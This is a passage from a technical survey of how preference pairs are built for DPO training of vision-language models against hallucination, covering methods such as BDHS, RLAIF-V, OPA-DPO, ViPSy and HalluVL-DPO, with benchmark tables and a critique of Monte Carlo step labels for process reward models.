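Guessing would give 50%, so 24% and 12% mean the reward models learned something that is reliably wrong on the other dataset. In POVID, the edited answer is always the worse one, and in RLHF-V it is always the better one. Amirloo and colleagues suspect that the reward models learned to tell edited text from original text. A policy trained with DPO could pick up the same cue, but that can't be all it learns, since POVID improved results on POPE.

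### Errors from a model that can barely see

Amirloo and colleagues also wanted negatives that needed no GPT-4. Their method, *bias-driven hallucination sampling* (BDHS), makes the model produce mistakes by hiding most of the image. A vision-language model receives an image as a long series of tokens, much like words. BDHS hides each of them with a probability of 99%, so the model has to guess from habit. Then it works as follows:

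1. The program splits a correct answer into sentences and cuts each at a random point.
2. The model finishes each sentence with the image mostly hidden. It sees the correct version of the earlier sentences, so one mistake doesn't lead to another.
3. If a sentence starts with "yes" or "no", the program swaps the word half the time, because the original word would often give away the rest of the answer.
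4. A separate language model measures how similar the new answer is to the correct one, on a scale where 1 means the same. Above 0.97, the program discards the new answer as a near-paraphrase and tries again. On the fifth try, the model writes the whole answer freely.

If the caption "A brown dog is asleep on a sofa. A book lies next to it." is cut after "on" and "lies", the model might write "A brown dog is asleep on the grass. A book lies open on a table." The start of each sentence stays the same, and the errors are ones the model is likely to make without the image.

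POVID adds noise to images for a similar purpose, but its token-by-token guesses often produce nonsense. For a photo of a blue and red jetliner, POVID produced "The imageliner in the image is not. white." BDHS produced "The jetliner in the image is white."

The similarity check catches paraphrases but doesn't test whether the new answer is false. When the correct answer named Big Ben, one version of BDHS wrote that the subject was a clock tower with a blue sky, which may well be true. APASI had the same problem when its model continued without an image, and the trained model got worse. BDHS did better, perhaps because its chosen answers are more informative than the vague rejected ones, so even a rejected answer that is true can help train the model to be specific.

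The next comparison isolates the effect of the rejected answers better than any other in the study, because every run used the same 5,000 POVID prompts, images and chosen answers.

| Source of rejected answers | POPE | MMHal-Bench, judge sees image | LLaVA-Bench | COCO recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 86.40 | 2.75 | 80.85 | 68.13 |
| GPT-4V | 88.18 | 2.93 | 81.89 | 71.80 |
| BDHS, before training | 88.75 | 2.71 | 86.33 | 75.58 |
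| BDHS, during training | 88.83 | 2.99 | 85.03 | 74.09 |

Training on BDHS negatives produced fuller descriptions and better answers to open questions than training on GPT-4V's errors. On POPE, the difference is too small to matter. On MMHal-Bench, BDHS helped only when the program kept generating new negatives as the model changed, and in that case it roughly matched GPT-4V's errors. Matching them on hallucination is still a good result because BDHS needs no outside model. However, the BDHS errors are artificial. The model made them because it lacked the full image, and it might never make them when given the full image.

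### Injected errors against the model's own answers

Amirloo and colleagues tested whether a model's own errors are always the best training data by comparing pairs sampled from LLaVA 1.6 with POVID's injected errors. They used online DPO, so LLaVA 1.6 wrote two answers to each POVID prompt during training, and the 34-billion-parameter version picked the better one. They also tried a mixture, choosing at random between an online pair and a ready-made one. These runs used all 17,000 POVID prompts.

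| Pairs | POPE | MMHal-Bench, judge sees image | LLaVA-Bench | COCO recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POVID's own | 88.09 | 3.07 | 78.63 | 73.48 |
| Online | 86.49 | 2.94 | 82.61 | 68.45 |
| Mixed | 88.03 | 3.10 | 82.75 | 74.53 |

Training on POVID's pairs, which contain injected errors, raised the POPE score from 86.40 to 88.09, while training on online pairs raised it only to 86.49. Two answers from the same model often share mistakes, and the model learns nothing about those mistakes when the answers are ranked. POVID's pairs always differ in an error, provided that GPT-4V inserted one correctly. Online pairs did better on LLaVA-Bench's open questions, and a mixture of the two kept the advantages of both.

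This is a limited counterexample to the claim that a model's own errors always make the best negative examples, because the chosen answers changed along with the rejected ones and POPE is well suited to the kind of errors in POVID. With RLHF-V's prompts, the POPE result was reversed, with online pairs scoring 85.40 and the human corrections 83.86. Online pairs also scored higher on LLaVA-Bench, 79.66 to 70.58. The judge also limits how much online pairs can help. When the 7-billion-parameter model judged its own answers to the POVID prompts, its MMHal-Bench score after training was 2.72, no better than before.

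The result of He and colleagues' small test, in which LLaVA-1.5's own errors worked better than an AI rewriter's, therefore doesn't generalize to every dataset. In this comparison, the source of an error seems to matter less than whether the preference pair isolates it and whether the model should move towards the chosen answer.

### Is the value in the rejected answers?

In *Continual SFT Matches Multimodal RLHF with Negative Supervision* (CVPR 2025), Zhu, Wang and colleagues argue that preference training works mainly because of the rejected answers. DPO pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected one down, while ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the chosen answers only pushes them up. They conclude that SFT is weaker because it lacks the downward push. They add that DPO pushes harder on the rejected answer than on the chosen one. That is true of the probability ratios, but the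 two pushes on the log-probabilities are equal, so this second argument gives their conclusion little support.

The nSFT method turns the model's mistakes into ordinary training examples. GPT-4 compares the model's answer with the correct one, using a list of error types such as colour, count and location. It then writes questions and correct answers about whatever the model got wrong. For book covers, the method simply compares the model's answer with the correct one, without GPT-4. If the model mistakes a travel book for a recipe book, the new examples are "Is this a travel book?" (yes) and "Is this a recipe book?" (no).

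Zhu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 on 10,000 examples from LLaVA's fine-tuning data. The CHAIR figure is the average of the metric's two usual rates, and TextVQA tests how well a model answers questions about text in images.

| Training | TextVQA | POPE | CHAIR (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0 | 85.9 | 32.0 |
| SFT on correct answers | 57.0 | 86.3 | 29.1 |
| DPO, correct answers over the model's own | 57.6 | 85.9 | 30.7 |
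| SIMA, the model ranks its own answers | 58.2 | 86.9 | 26.2 |
| nSFT | 58.4 | 87.4 | 25.4 |

Comparing the second and third rows is the fairest test of the argument, because both use the same correct answers and only DPO adds rejected ones. Zhu and colleagues ran this comparison on three datasets with three kinds of tests, and DPO did better in seven of the nine cases. One exception, shown in the table, was hallucination after training on LLaVA's long answers, which is the case closest to the caption datasets.

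DPO's reference policy also keeps the model near its starting point, which plain SFT doesn't do. When Zhu and colleagues added a penalty to SFT for drifting from the starting model, the penalty closed about two fifths to four fifths of the gap between SFT and another DPO method on three tests. Some of what they attribute to rejected answers is therefore probably due to the reference policy.

nSFT trains the model on correct answers to questions it got wrong, and never directly makes a wrong answer less likely. GPT-4 writes these correct answers after seeing the reference answer. Removing the chosen answers from training barely changed the POPE score (86.4 instead of 86.5 in that experiment), but the new questions already contained much of the same content. The 2024 preprint of *Continual SFT Matches Multimodal RLHF with Negative Supervision* also reports that training on book covers became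 unstable without the original answers. Removing the list of error types had a larger effect, leaving POPE at 86.0, so asking about specific mistakes does seem to help. Some of the gain on POPE may just come from practice with yes/no questions, which make up many of the new examples.

Evidence from text-only models suggests the opposite. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) gave each prompt five answers of different quality and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on different combinations. When the chosen answer was always the best one, scores on a conversation test ranged only from 33.6 to 36.5 as the quality of the rejected answer varied. When the rejected answer was always the worst one, improving the chosen answer raised the score from 25.8 to 36.5.

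They also have a theoretical result that bears on a model's own errors. Suppose the chosen answers are fixed, and the rejected ones are fresh random samples from the model. Then, for small $\beta$, DPO is nearly the same as SFT on the chosen answers with a penalty for drifting. The reason is that

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y|x)\big]=0,$$

so equal downward pushes on a model's own random samples cancel on average. In their experiment, this kind of DPO scored 37.6 and SFT 35.8. A model's own answers thus aren't useful negatives merely because they are its own. Somebody has to select the ones with errors, or edit the chosen answer so that the pair differs where the error is. RLHF-V and POVID both do this, so the result doesn't apply to them.

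On-policy negatives can still help in practice. When Pan and colleagues made 10% of the data on-policy, the score rose from 34.5 to 39.4 with good chosen answers, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 with poor ones. The score measured general answer quality, though, and a well-written caption can still mention a remote control that isn't in the image. Rejected answers may therefore matter more for reducing hallucination than for improving conversation.

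Amirloo and colleagues' results come from one small model released in January 2024 and may not hold for current models. Zhou and colleagues found that the effect of preference data changed between two versions of LLaVA. All the preference datasets they tested improved LLaVA 1.5 on MM-Vet, but VLFeedback, POVID and RLHF-V lowered the score of LLaVA 1.6, a much stronger model. Using more data from POVID or RLHF-V lowered it further.

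## Pairs from the model's own answers: RLAIF-V and OPA-DPO

When both answers in a pair come from the same model, the better one isn't marked by an editor's style or a stronger model's wording. But a judge still has to decide which answer is better, and both may contain the same mistake. In Apple's comparison, training LLaVA 1.6 on pairs of its own answers did not improve its MMHal-Bench score when the model also judged those answers.

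RLAIF-V, from May 2024, makes judging easier by checking one claim at a time. OPA-DPO, from January 2025, has GPT-4V correct the model's answers, then trains the model to produce the corrected answers before DPO begins. OPA-DPO also proposes a theory of why a model's own answers make better training data, but only part of it holds up.

### RLAIF-V: one question per claim

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF-V*, built their pairs without people or closed models. (The first author also led RLHF-V.) The method repeats these steps:

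1. The model being trained answers each prompt several times, with the same settings but different random seeds.
2. A small language model splits each answer into claims, leaving out opinions, and turns each claim into a yes/no question, such as "Is there a remote next to the dog?"
3. An open vision-language model answers the questions. A claim counts as false if "no" gets a higher probability than "yes".
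4. The answer with fewer false claims becomes the chosen one. Each prompt gives at most two pairs, and the program drops pairs with very short chosen answers until the average difference in length is less than a word.
5. The model trains on the pairs with plain DPO, and the updated model writes the answers for the next round. There are four rounds of 4,000 prompts.

The dog captions from earlier show how much information is lost between the third step and the fifth. "A brown dog is asleep on a sofa. A remote lies next to it" contains two false claims, that there is a remote and that it is next to the dog. "The image shows a black dog resting on a couch beside an open book" contains only one, about the colour, so it wins. The checker labels each claim, but DPO uses only the preference between whole responses, so training makes the false "black" more likely and the correct "brown" less likely.

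Even so, training with LLaVA-NeXT 34B as the checker cut the share of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions with an invented object from 54.5% to 10.5% on Object HalBench, below the checker's own 12.6%. People who checked 146 answers found errors in 44.5% of them, down from 67.1% before training. When OmniLMM 12B checked its own claims, its Object HalBench rate fell from 19.4% to 4.5%. Its error rate in the human check fell from 52.7% to 35.6%, compared with 45.9% for GPT-4V.

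A model can improve by checking its own answers because answering a direct question about an object is easier than describing an image without inventing any. HII-DPO's results also suggested this, since Qwen2.5-VL often described missing objects that it could correctly say were absent when asked.

Yu and colleagues tested how much the claim-by-claim checking mattered by asking the same checker for one overall score per answer instead:

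| Labels used to train LLaVA-1.5 | Pairs that people agreed with | Object HalBench: descriptions with an invented object | AMBER: accuracy on yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 54.5% | 73.5% |
| One score per answer | 66.7% | 53.1% | 73.5% |
| Claim by claim, 12B checker | 90.0% | 33.0% | 75.2% |
| Claim by claim, 34B checker | 96.7% | 20.6% | 80.5% |
| VLFeedback, scored by GPT-4V | 92.3% | 37.9% | 72.8% |

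Scoring whole answers was almost useless. Its 66.7% agreement is not far above guessing, because a pair counts as correct if the chosen answer is at least as good as the rejected one, which includes ties. Yu and colleagues don't say how many pairs people checked, but 66.7%, 90.0% and 96.7% exactly match 20, 27 and 29 pairs out of 30. The large differences in hallucination are better evidence than the agreement figures. He and colleagues later found a smaller gap in a similar test, because their whole-answer rankings were more useful. Here too, the finer checking must have helped by picking better winners.

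RLAIF-V's choice to count false claims rather than calculate their share also mattered. Suppose one answer has one false claim out of four, and a longer one has three out of fifteen. Counting ranks the short answer higher, while using shares ranks the long one higher (20% false against 25%). When Yu and colleagues switched from counts to shares, human agreement fell from 96.7% to 83.3% and the hallucination rate on Object HalBench rose from 13.3% to 27.1%.

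Counting rewards a model for claiming less. The length filter only partly prevents this, since a sentence like "The scene feels cosy" adds words without adding a claim to check. But claiming less doesn't seem to explain much of the improvement. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) later reported that the RLAIF-V model mentioned 50.4% of the annotated objects on AMBER, compared with 51.6% for the untrained model.

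A DPO-trained model can also serve as its own reward model, using DPO's implicit reward. In Best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. Choosing among 32 answers this way lowered RLAIF-V's hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 10.5% to 6.8%. The reward has to be averaged over tokens, since the sum favours short answers. In a test on LLaVA-1.5 with 64 answers, those chosen by the sum were 7.7 words shorter than usual, while those chosen by the average were 3.9 words longer.

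### Human corrections as the chosen answers

Another experiment tested whether the chosen answer also needs to come from the model. All three runs used the prompts from RLHF-V:

| Chosen answers | Rejected answers | Object HalBench: descriptions with an invented object | AMBER: accuracy on yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human corrections | Originals from other models | 28.5% | 76.4% |
| Human corrections | LLaVA-1.5's own | 25.7% | 73.3% |
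| LLaVA-1.5's own | LLaVA-1.5's own | 10.1% | 80.1% |

When the chosen answers were human corrections, using LLaVA-1.5's own errors as negatives made little difference. Replacing those corrections with LLaVA-1.5's own better answers made a large difference, even though the corrections were more accurate.

Yu and colleagues think the human-corrected answers introduced superficial stylistic patterns. In the second row, a correction of one model's text is paired with a different text by LLaVA-1.5, so the two texts differ in far more than accuracy. Yang and colleagues would point instead to the corrections being less probable under LLaVA-1.5 than its own answers. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because the last row changes both style and probability.

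Yu and colleagues have another explanation for the weakness of RLHF-V's own pairs, which is that they contain the wrong model's errors. Muffin wrote 38.7% of the original answers, LLaVA 1.0 wrote 28.8%, and LLaVA-1.5 wrote none. To see whether these models do badly on the same types of question, the researchers compared their scores on the eight types in MMHal-Bench. LLaVA-1.5's scores had almost no correlation with Muffin's (−0.09) or LLaVA 1.0's (−0.08), but correlated strongly with OmniLMM's (0.81).

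It is plausible that models differ in their natural errors, but these correlations are weak evidence for it. They are based on only eight numbers, each from just 12 questions. Without the questions about attributes, the correlation with OmniLMM drops to 0.46 and the one with LLaVA 1.0 rises to 0.32.

Another model's answers can still be useful. Pairs from the first round of OmniLMM's training also reduced hallucination in two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and two MiniCPM-V models, in some cases by more than in OmniLMM, which made fewer errors to start with and so had less room to improve. Adding human corrections from RLHF-V or rewritten answers from the HA-DPO dataset to RLAIF-V's pairs reduced hallucination further.

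### OPA-DPO: fine-tune on the corrections first

Yang and colleagues sort earlier methods into three classes and find a different fault in each:

- **Injection**, as in POVID: the errors don't come from the model, so training doesn't target its own.
- **Correction**, as in RLHF-V and HSA-DPO: an expert fixes a model's real errors, but the corrected answer may be one that the model is very unlikely to write.
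- **Self-generated pairs**, as in RLAIF-V: the model could easily have written either answer, but both may contain the same error, so the method needs a lot of data.

OPA-DPO tries to combine expert corrections with answers that the model is likely to write:

1. LLaVA-1.5 answers 4,800 prompts.
2. GPT-4V compares each answer with the image and a reference answer. It grades every sentence, notes whether an error comes from misreading the image, and rewrites wrong sentences with as few changes as possible.
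3. LLaVA-1.5 trains on the reference answers and the corrected answers with ordinary fine-tuning. This is the "on-policy alignment" in the method's name. The resulting model becomes the new starting point and reference policy.
4. DPO trains the model to prefer both the reference answer and the corrected answer to the original. The loss also includes mDPO's image-side comparison and anchor.

The figure of 4,800 slightly understates the work behind OPA-DPO, because its reference answers are chosen answers from RLAIF-V's dataset, which RLAIF-V had already sampled and checked.

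Yang and colleagues ran DPO with and without the fine-tuning in step 3, and also tested the model straight after step 3:

| Training | 7B: AMBER hallucination rate | 7B: AMBER coverage | 7B: Object HalBench | 13B: AMBER hallucination rate | 13B: AMBER coverage | 13B: Object HalBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 51.6% | 55.7% | 31.8% | 51.9% | 51.0% |
| Fine-tuning only | 23.2% | 52.8% | 28.0% | 21.4% | 54.1% | 31.3% |
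| DPO only | 22.6% | 48.0% | 23.0% | 27.5% | 50.4% | 32.7% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 11.6% | 47.9% | 13.0% | 12.8% | 48.3% | 16.3% |

The full OPA-DPO method roughly halved the error rates of DPO alone. In the same tests, the 7B version of RLAIF-V had error rates of 16.2% on AMBER and 16.0% on Object HalBench. OPA-DPO did somewhat better on both with less than a third of the pairs, but RLAIF-V had higher coverage (50.4%) and a lower hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench (38%, compared with 45% for OPA-DPO).

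The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of making the corrections more probable. Step 3 also trains the model on good answers for two extra epochs, which alone lowered the 7B model's AMBER rate by 11.5 points. DPO alone lowered it by 12.1 points, and the two together lowered it by 23.1, close to the sum of 23.6. If fine-tuning worked mainly by preparing the model for DPO, the combined gain should be clearly larger than the sum. It was for the 13B model on AMBER (19.0 points against 14.7), but on Object HalBench it was smaller than the sum for both models. A better control would fine-tune the model on equally good answers to other prompts before running the same DPO.

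The sentence grades had a smaller effect. OPA-DPO uses them to weight the corrected answers, and gives extra weight in the image-side loss to sentences where the model misread the image. Without either kind of weight, the 7B model's hallucination rate rose from 11.6% to 12.6% on AMBER and from 13% to 17% on Object HalBench. The published table assigns the largest weight, 2.5, to sentences without errors and the smallest, 1.0, to entirely wrong ones. This is the opposite of the paper's stated aim, so it may be a misprint.

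### Is the penalty infinite?

Yang and colleagues support step 3 with a mathematical argument. In DPO's objective, the penalty for drifting from the reference policy is proportional to the KL divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y|x)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}.$$

Suppose the new policy gives a corrected answer some fixed probability above zero. As the reference policy's probability for that answer approaches zero, the log ratio of the new probability to the reference probability grows without limit, and so does the KL penalty. *OPA-DPO* concludes that DPO can never teach the model an answer that the reference policy almost never gives. *P2-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeats the argument as a reason to train only on answers the model generates itself.

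The penalty is infinite only if the reference probability is exactly zero, and language models normally give every token, and therefore every answer, a nonzero probability. If a corrected answer has a reference probability of $e^{-100}$, or about 4 in $10^{44}$, raising its probability to 1% adds $0.01\times(100-4.6)\approx0.95$ to the KL divergence. With $\beta=0.1$, the penalty is less than 0.1. Making the answer about as likely as all others combined would take a reward advantage of about 10 points. That advantage is large but finite, since an answer with a 10-point lead wins 99.995% of the time in the Bradley-Terry model.

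An answer can also have a tiny probability even when the model wrote it. Yang and colleagues call an answer on-policy if its reference probability exceeds a small threshold $\epsilon$. If the model writes a 100-token answer and gives each token a probability of 0.7, the whole answer has a probability of $0.7^{100}$, or about 3 in $10^{16}$. Replacing one token with another that has a probability of 0.01 lowers the total by a factor of 70. An unedited answer that is 12 tokens longer would be about as improbable, so no single threshold can separate edited answers from unedited ones when their lengths vary this much.

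The average log-probability per token is a better measure, and Yang and colleagues use it in their experiments. On 200 answers that GPT-4V had substantially revised, plain DPO hardly changed this average, while OPA-DPO clearly raised it. For the 7B model, the KL divergence per token on these answers was 0.039 after plain DPO and 0.371 after OPA-DPO. With OPA-DPO, the model therefore learned the corrections while staying a finite and fairly modest distance from its starting point.

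Most of that distance (0.276) came from the fine-tuning, which has no penalty for drifting. It also used a learning rate 20 times as high as DPO's, though for fewer steps. DPO's small effect on the corrected answers may therefore be due to its lower learning rate as well as its penalty.

Improbable answers are hard to learn with DPO because it stops pushing once the two answers in a pair have moved far enough apart, regardless of where they started. A preferred answer that started out very improbable can therefore still be improbable at that point. Zhang and colleagues instead argue that the reward of an off-policy answer is infinite because its probability under the reference policy is close to zero. But the policy and the reference policy start out identical, so the policy's probability is just as small and every answer begins with an implicit reward of zero.

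Suppose the corrected answer has a log-probability of −70, while answers the model typically writes are around −40. Training raises the corrected answer's log-probability by 20 and lowers the rejected one's by 10. With $\beta=0.1$, the margin is 3, and the factor $\sigma(-\text{margin})$ that scales the gradient has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.047. Little training signal remains, but the corrected answer is still $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times less likely than a typical one. DPO has taught the model to rank the correction above the mistake without making it likely to write the correction. Fine-tuning on the corrections before DPO can solve this problem.

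### What an injected error leaves in place

Yang and colleagues separately claim that training on rejected answers with injected errors leaves the model's own errors largely unchanged. This can be true even when the chosen answers are easy to learn. POVID's chosen answers came from LLaVA's fine-tuning data, so by Yang and colleagues' reasoning, LLaVA was already likely to write them. POVID's problem would be that GPT-4V's injected errors differ from the ones LLaVA makes.

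An example with made-up numbers shows how far this is true. Suppose the model can finish the dog caption in only three ways. It can say that the object next to the dog is a book (correct) with probability 0.6, a remote (the model's own error) with probability 0.399, or a teapot (the word an editor has written) with probability 0.001.

The model calculates these probabilities from scores called logits. Raising a logit by 1 multiplies that answer's weight by $e\approx2.718$, and lowering it by 1 divides the weight by $e$. The three weights are then rescaled to add up to one. If the logits can move freely, DPO pushes the chosen answer's up and the rejected answer's down by equal amounts, and leaves the third alone. Suppose each moves by 1:

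| Answer | Before training | After training with "teapot" as the negative | After training with "remote" as the negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book (correct) | 0.600 | 0.803 | 0.917 |
| Remote (the model's own error) | 0.399 | 0.196 | 0.083 |
| Teapot (injected error) | 0.001 | 0.0002 | 0.0006 |

For example, when the injected error is the negative, the weights are $0.6e\approx1.631$, $0.399$ and $0.001/e\approx0.0004$, so the model's own error gets $0.399/2.030\approx0.20$ of the total weight. That share is about 0.08 when the model's own error is the negative instead.

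The DPO loss is the same in both cases because the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers has grown by 2. But the model still says "remote" more than twice as often when the negative was "teapot" as when it was "remote". Raising the correct answer alone would also have lowered the probability of "remote" to 0.20, while lowering "teapot" alone would have left it at 0.40. So the model's own error can still become less likely when the negative is injected, but in this example almost all of the improvement comes from raising the chosen answer.

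Most importantly, a table of three answers omits generalization. A real model calculates the logits for all answers with the same weights instead of storing each one separately, so a push on one answer also moves similar answers. If half of the push against "teapot" carried over to "remote", the probability of "remote" would fall to 0.13. The upward push for "book" can spread too, because the sentences are otherwise identical. If half of it also raised "remote", the probability of "remote" would fall only to 0.29. A real model can also replace one error with another that isn't in the table, such as "phone".

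How much carries over is therefore an empirical question, and it probably depends on how similar the errors are. In APASI, injecting objects that usually appear together worked better than injecting random ones. (An experiment of October 2026 compares reward models trained on edited captions with others trained on the policy's own errors.)

Measurements of POVID don't settle the question, because they differ widely between two papers. In Yang and colleagues' tests, POVID barely changed LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate on AMBER (34.7% to 34.3%) and lowered the rate on Object HalBench from 55.7% to 50.7%. In *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs*, published in June 2026, POVID lowered the AMBER rate from 36.8% to 28.7% and the Object HalBench rate from 51.3% to 31.6%. Neither paper explains the difference.

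### ViPSy: the model's own answers, with a visual cue

That 2026 paper introduces ViPSy, which has the model write its own answers but gives it some help in seeing what is in the picture:

1. The model describes a photo eight times, and an image generator draws each description.
2. A judge model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, compares each drawing with the photo and lists the objects that both show. It then merges the eight lists into a single *visual cue*. An invented object may appear in a drawing, but it won't match anything in the photo.
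3. The model describes the photo eight more times with the cue added to the prompt.
4. The judge picks the descriptions that match the photo best and worst, and these become the chosen and rejected answers.
5. The model trains on about 7,000 such pairs with plain DPO, without seeing the cue.

ViPSy lowered LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 51.3% to 4.0%, compared with 8.6% for both RLAIF-V and OPA-DPO in the same tests. On AMBER, the rate fell from 36.8% to 9.6%, compared with 15.8% for RLAIF-V and 13.7% for OPA-DPO. ViPSy also raised the model's score on CV-Bench, a test of spatial relations, counting and depth, from 61.9 to 64.4. RLAIF-V lowered that score to 42.4, so it reduced hallucination but weakened skills that caption tests don't measure. The paper doesn't report coverage for any of the methods.

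Another experiment kept the photos, cues and judge but had other models write the descriptions:

| Model that wrote both answers | Object HalBench: descriptions with an invented object | AMBER: descriptions with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 51.3% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 30.6% | 24.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 21.6% | 18.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 itself | 4.0% | 9.6% |

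LLaVA-1.5 learned far more from its own descriptions than from those of much stronger models. This is some of the best evidence for using a model's own answers, but it doesn't show which side of the pair matters, because the chosen and rejected answers both changed. The stronger models' answers might be hard for LLaVA-1.5 to learn, or their errors might differ from its own. The worst of eight descriptions by a strong model may also often contain no real error, so LLaVA-1.5 would learn very little about hallucination from the pair.

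The cue matters less than using the model's own answers. The paper averages five hallucination scores from Object HalBench and AMBER. The average was 25.2 before training, 7.1 when LLaVA-1.5 wrote its descriptions without a cue, and 3.7 with the full method. About five sixths of the improvement therefore came from sampling the model's own answers and judging them well. Cues made by comparing the photo with simple crops of itself, without an image generator, gave an average of 4.8.

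ViPSy's answers aren't strictly on-policy, because the model generated them with a cue that is missing during training. But they are close to what it would generate without the cue, and that seems to be enough.

The gains were again smaller on newer models. On Object HalBench, the rate fell from 9.0% to 7.6% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 8.3% to 7.3% for InternVL3.5, a difference of three or four descriptions out of 300. InternVL3.5 had more room to improve on AMBER, where its rate fell from 24.6% to 17.3%.

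### HalluVL-DPO: do the pairs transfer?

If a model learns best from its own answers, each new model needs its own dataset. In *When Prompts Override Vision*, Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026) tested whether two models could learn from each other's datasets. Their method, HalluVL-DPO, mainly targets questions with a false premise, such as "What colour is the chair?" when there is no chair. LLaVA-1.5 rejected the premise in 5.9% of such questions, and Qwen2-VL in 58.0%.

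Most of the training pairs come from the target model, which answers questions about generated images. The program adds a correct hint about which objects are present to get a good answer, and a false hint to get a bad one. After training on 20,000 pairs, LLaVA-1.5 rejected 83.5% of the false premises and Qwen2-VL rejected 80.4%.

Khayatan and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL on each other's pairs, and both models still improved. But LLaVA-1.5's pairs were less effective at teaching Qwen2-VL to reject false premises. Qwen2-VL's pairs taught LLaVA-1.5 to reject them, but made it worse at recognizing which objects were present. Each model tended to do best with its own data.

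So using a model's own answers helps but is not necessary. This test may also make transfer look easier than it is for captions, because "There is no chair in the image" is a useful reply for any model, while the objects a model invents in a description may be specific to that model.

Self-generated pairs can also differ in ways that reveal which answer is preferred, such as length. When the program added a hint on only one side of the pair, Qwen2-VL's chosen descriptions averaged 95 tokens and its rejected ones 185. A model trained only on these pairs hallucinated less, but its captions shrank by more than 70%. Adding opposite hints on both sides brought the averages to 106 and 103 tokens.

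Some of the most useful negatives in HalluVL-DPO came from GPT-5 mini rather than the target model. For questions about objects that were in the image, Khayatan and colleagues made one set of pairs with hints and another in which GPT-5 mini wrote a plausible wrong answer, such as red and yellow lights instead of blue and white. They then left out one type of pair at a time, keeping the total at 20,000. Leaving out the GPT-5 mini pairs lowered scores on every benchmark, generally by more than leaving out the hinted pairs for the same questions. The hints only indicated whether an object was present or absent, so they produced little variety in the details, while GPT-5 mini could get the details wrong in many more ways.

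## Labels on reasoning steps: VisualPRM400K and VL-PRM300K

Developers can use the final result of a reasoning problem to label every step of a solution automatically, without paying anyone to read it. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *VisualPRM*, used this method to build VisualPRM400K, which came out in March 2025. They trained a process reward model on it and used its scores to pick the best of several solutions to a problem. (Step labels can also train the policy itself, as the next section describes.)

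### Step labels made from final answers

The method estimates a probability by repeated random trials, so researchers call its results Monte Carlo labels:

1. Models from the InternVL2.5 family write four solutions to each question about an image. A program splits each solution into at most 12 steps.
2. For each step, a model receives the image, the question and the solution up to that step, and completes the solution 16 times.
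3. The program compares the 16 final answers with the answer key. The score of step $i$ is
$$mc_i=\frac{\text{number of correct completions}}{\text{number of sampled completions}}.$$
4. The step counts as correct if $mc_i>0$, which means that at least one of the 16 completions reached the right answer.

The dataset contains about 400,000 solutions with 2 million steps, so building it required roughly 32 million completions. About 10% of the steps count as incorrect.

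The last rule can label a wrong step as correct. Suppose a bar chart shows sales of 40 in May and 25 in June, and the question is how far sales fell. A solution starts with "The bar for May reaches 45." In 15 completions, the model keeps this number and answers 20. In the sixteenth, it rereads the chart, corrects the number and answers 15. The step's score is 1/16, so the misreading goes into the training data as a correct step.

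This can happen often. If each completion has a probability $p$ of reaching the right answer, the chance that at least one of 16 does so is $1-(1-p)^{16}$. A false step therefore has a 56% chance of counting as correct when $p=5\%$, and an 81% chance when $p=10\%$. Correct steps can also be mislabeled. If a problem is so hard that the model solves the rest only 5% of the time, a correct step has a 44% chance of counting as wrong.

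A stricter threshold would catch the misread chart, but it can't catch every false step. In the earlier example of three boxes with four apples each, one solution began "There are four boxes. Each box holds three apples." Nearly every completion from there will multiply 4 by 3 and get the correct answer, 12, so the second sentence would score close to 1 even though it is false. These process labels come entirely from outcome labels on 16 other solutions, so they measure whether the model can still succeed after a step, not whether the step is true.

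The results can be odd. One of the dataset's published examples asks for the date in a letter that contains the note "11/20". The solution's first line only announces that steps will follow, and 1 of the 16 completions from it was correct. For a later step that quotes "11/20" and interprets it as 20 November, 9 of 16 were correct. For the last step, "Final answer: 11/20", none were correct, presumably because the answer key writes the date differently.

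### Can better filtering fix the labels?

Wang, Gao and colleagues tried requiring more than one completion to reach the right answer before labeling a step correct, but the reward model got slightly worse. When they required more than 25% of completions to succeed, the accuracy of the solutions it picked fell from 41.1% to 40.0%. A higher threshold correctly labels some chart misreadings as errors, but it also labels some correct steps in hard problems as errors.

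It may be better to leave doubtful steps out than to relabel them. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, examined a later release of the dataset, in which only 3.57% of the 3.17 million steps count as incorrect. They trained the same model on three subsets, each a quarter of the data: a random one, one with the lowest average Monte Carlo scores, and one that favoured solutions mixing correct and incorrect steps. The mixed subset gave the best reward model and the random one the worst.

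The mixed and low-scoring quarters contained similar shares of incorrect steps (11.0% and 12.6%), so the number of errors can't explain why the mixed one did better. Li, Huang and colleagues think the low-scoring quarter has many steps with only a few successful completions, which act like mislabelled errors. The two quarters probably also differ in difficulty, so the comparison supports this explanation but doesn't prove it. But training on a tenth of the data, chosen by their rule favouring mixed solutions whose correct steps have high scores, matched training on the full dataset.

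*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) makes a similar diagnosis for language models. It lets the reward model revise the labels during training when the model is confident that they are wrong. This improved detection of wrong steps by up to 27 points compared with training on the noisy labels.

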